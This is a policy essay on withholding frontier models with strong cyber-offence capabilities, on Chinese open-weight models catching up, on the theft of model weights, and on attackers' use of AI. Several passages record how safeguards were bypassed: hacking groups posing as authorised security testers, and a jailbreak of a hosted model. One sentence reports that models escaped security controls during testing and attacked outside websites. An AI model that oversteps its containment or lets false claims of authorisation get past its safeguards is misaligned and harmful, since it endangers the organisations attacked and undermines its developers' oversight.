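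OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It concluded that releasing a model in stages gave researchers time to study it, and that developers could coordinate such delays, though with difficulty. GPT-2 is weak evidence about dangerous models because the full version did little obvious harm once it was public. It was also cheap to copy, while a leading model in 2026 costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

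### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Generative AI Newsletter's *Anthropic's new AI too dangerous to release* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the twelve partners in the scheme, Project Glasswing. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Anthropic still had not put the model on general release in November.

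The company was worried about the model's ability to attack software. An attacker needs a vulnerability, which is a flaw in a program, and an exploit, which is a way to use that flaw to do damage. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that Mythos Preview could find complex vulnerabilities, turn them into small footholds, and combine the footholds into a complete attack. They work at Anthropic, but outside evidence supports them. In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI gathered results from about fifteen cyber benchmarks and judged the model a major advance in developing exploits.

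AISI tested the model on "The Last Ones", its simulated 32-step network attack, which starts after the attacker has got into the network. The model has to survey the network, break into web applications, steal passwords, move from machine to machine, tamper with the system that builds the company's software, and finally steal data. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

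Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulated attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI cautions that the simulated network has no defenders and that models are not penalized for setting off alarms. The result therefore shows that Mythos Preview could take over a small, badly protected network, but not how it would do against a well-defended one.

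Anthropic was the only developer with such a result for a few weeks at most. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later in April. *AISI Evaluates OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a summary from 1 May, reports that GPT-5.5 finished the attack in two of ten attempts. AISI soon raised the count to three, the same as Mythos Preview's. AISI took this as a sign that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

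By then Anthropic had improved its own model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, tested a version of Mythos Preview saved after further training. That version completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, an attack on industrial control equipment that no model had completed before, in three of ten. A rival that matched April's Mythos Preview was therefore still behind Anthropic's May version.

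### When Chinese models caught up

The answer depends on which of Mythos's abilities is measured. Chinese developers first matched its ability to find flaws. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 13 June, and SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that it performed in roughly the same range as Mythos on targeted tests of finding vulnerabilities. Such tests are easier than searching a whole program for an unknown flaw. GLM-5.2 also got only 11 steps into "The Last Ones" on average.

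Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, was the first open-weight model known to finish the simulated attack, in one of its ten attempts. Chance alone could explain the difference in success rate between K3 and the first Mythos Preview, because a model with a true success rate of 30% would finish one attempt or none about 15% of the time (0.7¹⁰ + 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹). But K3 averaged 17 steps, close to Opus 4.6 and well short of the first Mythos Preview's 22, which suggests that the difference was real. K3 also solved none of the problems in the harder of two sets in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a report by the AI security testing company Irregular.

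A low success rate offers limited protection when attempts are cheap. An attacker who succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt has a chance of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ of succeeding at least once in n attempts. To reach a 90% chance, a model with a 30% success rate needs 7 attempts and one with a 10% rate needs 22. AISI reports that a full run with Claude Opus cost about $85 at advertised prices, so 22 attempts at that price would cost less than $2,000. On a real network, though, the early failures might alert the defenders.

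Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to Mythos at writing exploits. Anthropic found that it produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Z.ai's own results showed a larger gap. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on one test of exploit writing, while Mythos 5 scored 78%. On another, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. Z.ai had good reason to make its model look strong, so the large gap it reported deserves more weight than the small one Anthropic found. The two companies may also have compared GLM-5.3 with different versions of Mythos.

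| Ability | First Chinese model to show it | Days after 7 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws about as well as Mythos in targeted tests | GLM-5.2, 13 June | 67 |
| Finishing "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts | Kimi K3, 16 July (weights promised by 27 July) | 100 (111 for the weights) |
| Writing working exploits almost as often as Mythos, in Anthropic's test | GLM-5.3, weights in late August | about 140 |
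| Finishing "The Last Ones" at least three times in ten | none in AISI's published results | not yet known |

By July, four closed models on general release had also finished "The Last Ones", according to UK AISI and CAISI. But their developers had not made this ability freely available. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

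#### Chinese developers' own restraint

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August because the model was skilled at exploiting security flaws, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. It first gave access to selected partners and described this step in language that echoed Project Glasswing, according to the Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, told them he knew of no Chinese developer that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

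Moonshot went further in October, removing material about hacking from the data it used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro. It said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The model scored 81% on Moonshot's internal test, while a similar version trained without these precautions scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The precautions thus doubled the failure rate, but K3.1 Pro still beat its predecessor. Nobody outside the company has checked the figures.

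Anthropic's example may have influenced these decisions. The Chinese government may have influenced them too, since it proposed banning exports of some AI hacking tools the week before Moonshot's announcement. That proposal cannot explain Z.ai's delay two months earlier, though officials may have said privately what they wanted. Whatever the reason, when a follower deliberately weakens its model, the leader's restraint stays effective for longer.

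Restraint by one country can also encourage its rivals to build their own models. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Mythos and a cyber version of GPT-5.5 as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability. He did not accuse anyone of using either against China. But a government that feels threatened by a foreign model it cannot buy has a strong reason to develop its own and keep it secret, and public tests would not reveal such a model.

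### GPT-6 Astra's restricted abilities

OpenAI held back only part of a model. On 1 September 2026 it said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its own risk framework. Two days later it began releasing Astra, first to selected organisations and then to subscribers and businesses. The general version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI said it would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and it plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

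As of early December, no published test appears to show a foreign model matching the restricted abilities. Irregular found that Astra completed nine of ten attack scenarios, while GLM-5.3 completed three of thirteen at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. The Straits Times notes that the two tests were not identical. It also reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, estimated GLM-5.3 to be about four months behind the leading American models on cyber tasks. A rival four months behind Astra would match it in January 2027, so three months without a match does not yet show that the policy has worked.

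A split release earns revenue and gives the public most of the model's benefits, but its safety depends on the refusals. A customer who finds a jailbreak immediately gets the restricted abilities, which is what the White House feared when Amazon found one in Claude Fable 5. Refusals also hinder developers who train their own models on a model's answers, because a model that refuses to write exploits gives them none to copy.

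### The adaptation buffer

In 2025, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, made the best-known case for using such delays. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* argues against trying to keep dangerous abilities from terrorists and criminals indefinitely, because the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly and enforcement would have to cover more and more people and machines. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with enough soil.

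She would use the time before an ability spreads to prepare for it, and calls this time an adaptation buffer. It runs from the date when experts can clearly forecast that an ability is coming to the date when it is widely available:

buffer = date of wide availability − date of clear forecast

A developer can lengthen the buffer by withholding a model, and testers can do so by giving earlier warning. Defenders then have to use the time. Toner's examples include helping power and water companies rework their security, building the best models into defensive software, and planning how to recover from a major attack. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) for reducing the harm an ability does after it spreads, because controlling its spread becomes harder as more developers can build it.

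Forecasts underestimated how fast AI models' cyber capabilities would grow in 2026. AISI measures the longest cyber tasks that models can complete at least 80% of the time, with length defined as the time an expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. An organisation that had planned around the November estimate would have expected the length to multiply by 2.8 in a year, compared with 5.9 under the February estimate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded both trends.

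Toner accepts that the strategy might fail. A new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, or power companies might be unable to change in time. She also does not claim that it would protect against an AI system that escapes human control. She argues that a short delay, used urgently, does more good than attempting a permanent ban.

#### Fixing flaws

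Project Glasswing was an attempt to use such a buffer. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic wanted software companies and volunteer programmers to find and repair flaws before attackers got next-generation models. By the time of the announcement, programmers had already repaired some of the flaws Mythos Preview had found.

Z.ai said it would use its two-week delay to test and strengthen its safety and security controls. Ding and Anderson report that it also warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3's weights. It has listed 2,436 vulnerabilities it found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux operating system, but the list does not show how many have been fixed. Two weeks gives volunteers very little time to check and fix even a fraction of them.

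A fix protects only the people who install it. Suppose half of the machines that still have a flaw receive the fix each month, a plausible rate for phones and browsers that update themselves. After five months, roughly the interval between Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights, about 3% would still be exposed (1/2⁵). If it took six months for half to receive the fix, which is plausible for factory equipment that operators rarely switch off, 56% would still be exposed after five months. Slow updating is more dangerous because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the fix changed.

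Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start in searching for flaws. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone, more defenders would have searched, but so would more attackers. The value of the head start depends on how many attacks it prevented. Nobody can observe that directly, so even a complete count of repairs would not show how much the limited release achieved.

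### The cryptography warnings of late 2026

Withholding a model can also allow time to replace encryption, which takes much longer than repairing ordinary software. Public-key cryptography lets two computers agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper sees every message between them. It relies on calculations that no known method can reverse in a reasonable time on existing computers. A large quantum computer could reverse the calculations used in today's common systems, so governments are moving to "post-quantum" standards. Two of these, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

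On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published papers in which unreleased Claude models had found a new method for some of the problems behind those two standards. The company said the result lowered its long-term confidence in the standards but did not lead to a practical attack, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws*. Among outside cryptographers, Noah Stephens-Davidowitz of Cornell said running the method against lattice systems would take unrealistic amounts of computing power, and Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan said it did not improve on existing attacks against the standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*.

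Two days later the NSA told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to stronger cryptography. It said AI companies had privately disclosed weaknesses in encryption now in use. Despite the timing, an American official said the warning concerned a different discovery from those in Anthropic's papers, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Neither the official nor the agencies named the companies or the affected systems, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are.

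The NSA also issued a milder joint statement with the Office of the National Cyber Director and CISA, the agency that protects civilian infrastructure. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to current cryptography. But they expected criminals and hostile states to gain the same abilities eventually, and wanted to upgrade the country's systems before then, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). The government could follow Toner's strategy because the companies hadn't published the weakness first. If they had, attackers and defenders would have learned of it on the same day.

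The time left to complete the change looks short. A 2026 executive order moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, which still leaves about four years, while Chinese models have been trailing American ones by months. A rival model might not rediscover the weakness, because mathematical discoveries depend partly on luck and on which problems a developer chooses, but officials cannot safely assume that none will do so before the deadline.

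Some secrets are already beyond the reach of any upgrade. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read once they can break the encryption. The cryptographer Michele Mosca described the problem with a simple inequality. An organisation is already too late if

x + y > z

where x is the number of years its data must stay secret, y is the number of years it needs to replace its cryptography, and z is the number of years until someone can break the old system. With records that must stay secret for ten years and a replacement that takes four, it is safe only if the old system will last at least fourteen. Withholding an AI model can increase z, but by months.

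Secrecy also does damage when a finding turns out to be harmless. Speculation about Anthropic's result had grown for weeks, and Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne said there had been little reason to keep it secret for so long. A false alarm might lead organisations to stop replacing their cryptography until they know which standards are safe. Daniele Micciancio of the University of California, San Diego, warned that this would leave them with older systems that are much easier for a quantum computer to break.

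### Defenders outside the chosen group

A limited release helps the organisations that receive the model far more than others. Apple and Microsoft can repair their own products and send the fixes to hundreds of millions of users who don't have Mythos Preview. But a hospital with a program that a local contractor wrote twenty years ago has no supplier in Project Glasswing to check it for flaws. Once a model of similar skill becomes available for download, attackers can use it to examine that program, and the hospital may not have started checking it by then.

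Moonshot uses this argument to defend open weights, which it says let more organisations inspect their own software, including older systems that get little attention. The company has a commercial interest in open models, but AISI also sees advantages for users, who can run such models without sending data to the developer and adapt them to particular tasks. A hosted model may refuse to analyse malicious code for a defender who depends on it, because a request to study an attack can look much like a request to carry one out.

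More access to withheld models would not solve every problem. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI advised organisations to install updates promptly, restrict who can use each system and keep good records of activity, none of which requires a frontier model. The organisations least able to do this often lack staff more than software. Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor expects critical infrastructure and organisations with few resources to struggle to move fast enough on cryptography. A developer that withholds a model could help such organisations by paying experts to use it on their behalf.

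Foreign defenders are in an even weaker position if an American company chooses which partners get access and American officials influence the choice. A bank in Brazil faces the same attackers as one in Chicago. If the Brazilian bank cannot use the best American model for defence, its best alternative may be a Chinese open-weight model.

### Stolen weights

All these delays depend on the developer keeping the weights to itself. Someone who stole the weights would have the model immediately, and would need far fewer chips to run it than the developer used to train it.

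Sharing weights with approved users is especially risky. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to selected researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. Customers of a hosted model can't leak its weights because they receive only its answers. A thief would have to break into the developer's systems or recruit an employee.

Large models are a little harder to steal because their weights take longer to copy. A model with three trillion weights, at one byte each, fills three terabytes. If the developer limits data leaving the secure system to one megabyte a second, copying the whole model takes about 35 days, and someone may notice in that time. A thief could shorten this by compressing the weights or taking a physical storage device, and an insider might be able to lift the limit.

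There is little public evidence about how well developers protect their models' weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND listed 38 ways to attack weights and judged that no developer could yet withstand a determined operation by the most capable states. Events in 2026 give little reassurance that this has changed. Over the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their models had got past security controls during tests and attacked other organisations' websites, as Ding and Anderson recount. These incidents show that leading developers had misjudged the security of their own systems, although the failures were in containing models rather than in keeping thieves out.

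The secret findings are even easier to steal than the models. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* warns that thieves could take any code-breaking methods that AI companies discover. Such a method might fit in a few pages, so a limit on outgoing data would not prevent its theft, and an intelligence service would not need a large data centre to understand it. Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of a leading American model's weights, but a state that had stolen them would have good reason to keep quiet and use the model only where nobody could recognise it.

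## Open-weight models in the hands of other states and non-state actors

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to copy, so nobody needs to steal them. A Russian ministry or a ransomware gang can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in December 2026, as easily as a university can. What they can do with it depends on their hardware and skill.

### Why publication is permanent

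Model weights are ordinary files, so a developer can stop offering them and ask websites to delete their copies, but it cannot find the copies on private disks. Users also alter and rename models, and build them into products without disclosing where the models came from. In their joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China therefore judged Chinese models far harder to trace than the Chinese telecoms equipment that Congress set aside $5 billion to replace.

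The same thing happened with ARTEX, an open-source Chinese program that lets a language model attack computer networks. Its developer withdrew the code in October 2026 because hackers were misusing it, but copies still circulate, including a commercial edition, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. ARTEX is a tool, not a model, and its files are much smaller than a model's weights, but the weights of even a very large model fit on one or two ordinary hard disks.

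When people run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer cannot see their requests or refuse them. The developer also cannot fix copies that have already been downloaded. If testers find that a hosted model helps too readily with cyberattacks, its developer can change the model for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but attackers will keep the old one.

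Safeguards built into a model give limited protection because users can train them away. The House committees estimated that removing them from GLM-5.3, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology had called the open-weight model most capable of cyberattacks so far, would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. Leaving hacking material out of the training data, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro, should last longer because a user has to teach the model the missing skill. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that this was a good compromise but that no method removes the risk completely.

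A published model does become outdated, however. Unless someone trains it further, a copy of K3.1 Pro will be no better at finding software flaws in 2028 than it is now, while defenders will have newer models.

### What it takes to run one

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold all its weights in fast memory:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Users often compress each weight to 4 bits, which somewhat reduces the model's quality. At that size, the roughly three trillion weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro need 1.5 terabytes. Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so six would hold the weights. A standard server has eight, which leaves room for the text that users send.

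The table uses the November rental price of $7.19 an hour for a B300. Amazon Ergo's size, 1.1 trillion weights, comes from the name of Raschka's entry for the model. The last row uses the largest model size that Alibaba said in September it planned to build, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

| Model | Weights | Memory at 4 bits each | Suitable hardware | Rent per hour |
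|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | one gaming graphics card with 24 GB | typically under $1 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB | four B300s | about $29 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | about 3 trillion | 1,500 GB | eight B300s | about $58 |
| Alibaba's largest planned size | 10 trillion | 5,000 GB | 24 B300s | about $173 |

Renting a server to run Kimi K3.1 Pro around the clock would cost about $41,000 a month. Many criminal gangs could afford that, and an attacker who needed the model for one weekend would pay less than $3,000. Buying the server would cost several hundred thousand dollars.

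Training a model takes far more computing than running it. In one intrusion in October 2026, a hacking group's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. Running a model takes about two operations per active weight per token, so reading them with a model of DeepSeek-V3's design would take 2 × 37 billion × 1.4 billion, or 1.0 × 10²⁰ operations. Pretraining V3 took about 32,000 times as many. Eight H200 chips working at 40% of their rated speed could do the reading in about nine hours. The computing actually needed is probably less, because agents resend much of the same text and the software can reuse stored results.

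Chip controls designed to limit training do little to stop anyone from running a finished model. The November 2026 rule on rented chips applies only above a limit that it takes 223 B300s to exceed, and a server running Kimi K3.1 Pro would use less than 4% of that limit.

Far more groups can afford to run a frontier model than to train one. The cost of running one mainly affects people with little money or technical skill, and groups that dare not use anyone else's computers. Such a group could run Qwen 3.8-27B on a gaming computer, but that model's score on Artificial Analysis's index is less than half of K3.1 Pro's. Cost also limits governments that want to use a model on a whole population, because they would need thousands of servers.

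An attacker who lacks the hardware to run an open-weight model can pay one of the many companies that run these models for customers. The company can then see the attacker's requests and close the account, but the attacker can move to another company that offers the same model.

### What hackers have used

The security company CrowdStrike studied four hacking groups active between May and August 2026. The groups mostly used Anthropic's Claude, a hosted model, along with some of DeepSeek's open-weight models, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), a summary of a report in WIRED. One group broke into at least 15 organisations while attacking Argentine health care. All four got past the models' safeguards, often by claiming to be doing authorised security tests.

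In late September and early October, a hacker stole data on more than 67,000 people from seven South Korean financial firms, according to The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026). CrowdStrike found that the hacker mainly ran ARTEX with DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, and also used Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6. The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike thinks the hacker was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money, but that the police had not identified anyone.

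The hacker probably reached DeepSeek's model through a reseller, according to The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks* (2026). If so, someone other than the hacker was running the model and could have cut off their access. That would have achieved little unless other sellers did the same.

Later in October, a hacking group linked to China attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes how the group combined ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. CrowdStrike confirmed that the hackers broke into nine of the organisations, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). A person chose the targets and gave instructions in Chinese, and the methods were familiar. Against a Greek government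 body, for example, the agent used login keys that were in a 2022 file and that the victim had probably never changed. This suggests that a model several months behind the frontier can exploit poor security on a large scale.

Russian state hackers appear to have used an open-weight Chinese model too. In July 2025 Ukraine's cyber-response agency described malware that it linked, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a group in Russian military intelligence. The malware used Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Coder to write commands for searching infected computers. It accessed the model through Hugging Face, an American website that stores and runs open-weight models.

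North Korean hackers have relied on hosted American models. The group Kimsuky used ChatGPT in July 2025 to make a photograph for a forged South Korean military ID, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korean hackers use AI-generated fake IDs to target South Koreans* (2025). Other North Koreans used Claude to get remote jobs at large American companies under false identities and to do some of the coding for them.

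| User and date | Model | Type | Who could cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT28 (Russia), July 2025 | Qwen 2.5 Coder | open-weight | Hugging Face, for the copy it ran |
| Kimsuky (North Korea), July 2025 | ChatGPT | hosted, American | OpenAI |
| Group linked to the Chinese state, September 2025 | Claude | hosted, American | Anthropic |
| Four groups, May to August 2026 | mostly Claude, some DeepSeek | both | Anthropic, for Claude |
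| Korean bank hacker, autumn 2026 | DeepSeek, GLM-5.3, Grok 4.6 | both | the probable reseller, for DeepSeek; Grok's developer |
| Vapor Panda (China), October 2026 | DeepSeek and an unidentified model | open-weight, perhaps also hosted | unknown |

This record probably understates how often attackers run models on their own machines. Anthropic and OpenAI find misuse in their logs, which don't record the use of open-weight models on other people's machines. CrowdStrike learned about the four groups and the Korean hacker because they left files on servers that anyone could open. A careful attacker with a private copy of DeepSeek would leave little evidence of which model they had used.

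Help Net Security also describes attacks on schools and universities in Africa and Latin America in which the model ran on the attackers' own server. If that is literally true, the attackers must have had its weights, but the article does not name the model.

It is also hard to say how much harm the models added. State-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began giving routine tasks to AI, according to Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026). The attacks might have increased anyway, and more attacks do not always mean more successful ones.

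There is much less evidence on terrorism. Supporters of Islamic State have made propaganda videos with AI-generated newsreaders. In 2025 American investigators said that the man who blew up a Tesla truck in Las Vegas had asked ChatGPT about explosives, and that the bomber of a California fertility clinic had used an AI chat program for similar research. Neither man acted for a terrorist organisation, and ChatGPT is a hosted model, not an open-weight one. There is no widely reported case of a terrorist group using an open-weight model to build a weapon. That may change as the models improve, and such use would be hard to detect in advance.

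### Russia, Iran, North Korea and the Gulf states

Russian companies build products on Chinese weights. T-Bank, one of the country's largest banks, has published T-Pro, a family of language models adapted from Alibaba's Qwen. The search company Yandex started from Qwen's weights when it trained a version of YandexGPT in 2025. The state-controlled bank Sberbank says it trained its GigaChat models itself, so Russia does not depend entirely on downloaded weights. But none of these models is near the frontier, so the weights Chinese developers publish probably give Russia better models than it could make alone.

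Iranian developers have used American weights in the same way. The company Part AI adapted Meta's Llama 3 to make Dorna, a Persian-language model. Iranian state hackers, however, have used hosted models. In January 2025 Google said they were the heaviest users of its Gemini model among the state-backed groups it tracked. It found little Russian use and suggested that Russian hackers might be avoiding Western services or running models locally.

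Almost all of North Korea's known AI use involves hosted models, even though American developers refuse to serve the country. The likely reason is that a North Korean with a false identity can use the best models for a few dollars, without setting up a server. The country may also be running open-weight models that outsiders can't see. If American developers got better at checking identities, North Korean hackers could switch to open-weight models, which are only a few months behind the best hosted ones.

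The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, by contrast, buy American chips under licence from Washington. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to buy up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each. At eight chips a copy, either company could run more than 4,000 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Open-weight models weaken the influence that such licences give the United States. An Emirati university built its K2 Think model on Qwen, and Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, said in 2025 that it was running DeepSeek in its own data centre. American officials could in effect switch off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but they cannot switch off Chinese models running on chips already sold. They can only block further chip sales. They could make future licences conditional on not running Chinese models, but an inspector who can count chips would still find it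 hard to tell which weights the chips are running.

### What an American ban on publishing weights would remove

To prohibit its developers from publishing new weights from January 2027, the United States would first have to change its export rules, which generally exempt published weights. Even then, every Chinese open-weight model would remain available. Amazon Ergo, Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam would too, because people have already downloaded them.

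The ban would therefore take nothing away on the day it began. Afterwards it would withhold American models, but foreigners could use better Chinese ones instead, since Ergo trails K3.1 Pro by about three months. A Russian agency that wanted the best downloadable model would be unaffected, while American and allied companies would lose their alternatives to Chinese models.

In 2024 the ban would have removed more. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was probably the best open-weight model when it came out that July. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 came close to it on many tests in September, and DeepSeek-V3 passed Llama in December. Without Llama, people who rely on downloads would have waited roughly two to five months for a comparable model, and might have waited longer if Chinese developers learned much from the Llama models.

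A ban might also matter for particular abilities. Moonshot deliberately made K3.1 Pro worse at hacking, so an American model with a lower overall score could still become the best one to download for cyberattacks. The same could happen in biology. A rule that covered only models with such an ability would burden American developers less than a general ban, and it would make a difference whenever no Chinese developer had released a model that matched that ability.

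### If China stopped publishing

If China decided to stop releasing open-weight models, the effect would be larger, though not immediate. K3.1 Pro would remain the best model to download until a better American one appeared. If American open-weight models continued to trail China's by about three months, users would get each new level of ability about that much later.

American companies might not keep to that pace. Some may publish weights mainly to compete with Chinese models, and might stop once that competition ended. Others might see a chance to win the customers Chinese developers had given up. If developers in both countries stopped, users would be limited to the models they had already downloaded and those that smaller developers elsewhere could produce.

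Beijing has moved towards controlling publication but not towards ending it. In July officials discussed limits on overseas access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). On 16 October the Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies and gave misuse by non-state actors as one reason. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the draft would require a licence to export the weights of a model that passes any one of three thresholds:

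- at least 10²⁶ operations of training compute
- at least two trillion weights
- a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage

By 20 October, no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold, and the largest had used about a fifth of the computing needed to reach it. Only four had passed the second. The third is so vague that it could cover almost any leading model. Press accounts differ on whether a model must also have been trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information that could endanger national security if it leaked.

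China's draft export rule has large exceptions. It would not apply to weights that are already public, which gives developers a reason to publish new models before the rule becomes final. Officials also promised simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. Foreigners could still use Chinese models over the internet without a licence, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

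Until the final rule takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026). *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that an account linked to the state broadcaster said AI companies could continue commercial work "as usual". On 4 November Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, which is well above the two-trillion threshold, and this is good evidence that Beijing was not yet trying to stop such releases. The public consultation ran until 15 November, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026).

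The evidence from the companies is mixed. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model in November without the weights, and that Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before release. But Alibaba had also kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025, long before the draft, so it may just want customers to pay for its best models. The House committees note that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Criminals who have the weights can ignore these terms.

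Export licences would also let Beijing give a model's weights to Russia or Iran while refusing them to others, and outsiders might never know. Criminals would take a greater risk using a Chinese model available only as a hosted service, because its developer could see their requests. But the United States would then depend on Chinese companies and officials to stop attacks on American targets.

### American measures against Chinese models

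American policy in late 2026 was mostly about which AI models Americans use. The Department of Homeland Security has ordered federal civilian agencies to keep DeepSeek out of their systems, and the order became public in October. House committees want to extend this to all Chinese models and to federal contract work. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, they also want to remove Chinese models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and stop organisations from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants.

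The committees' 12 recommendations also include a standard for recording where a model came from and a list of the AI components in each product, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. Such a list would help because companies often do not know which model is inside the software they buy. Reuters reported in September that even a federal website was using an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

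Three people told Reuters in November that the Trump administration's Treasury and White House science office had discussed a milder step, which would make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Hindustan Times reported that it was unclear whether the idea had much support. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service, says its AI runs overwhelmingly on American models and that American providers run the few Chinese ones.

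Disclosure could change the behaviour of companies that worry about their reputation. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor, which built its Composer 2 coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". But price gives companies a reason to keep using them, since American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, reports that 60% of the tokens Americans sent through the routing service OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, mostly Chinese. That figure leaves out companies that run the models on their own machines, where a ban would be hardest to enforce.

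If all these measures worked, American companies and agencies would depend less on Chinese developers, but a hacker in Minsk could still download GLM-5.3. Chinese developers might lose some paying customers and have slightly less reason to publish, but the House committees say state funds and subsidised computing already help them sustain heavy losses.

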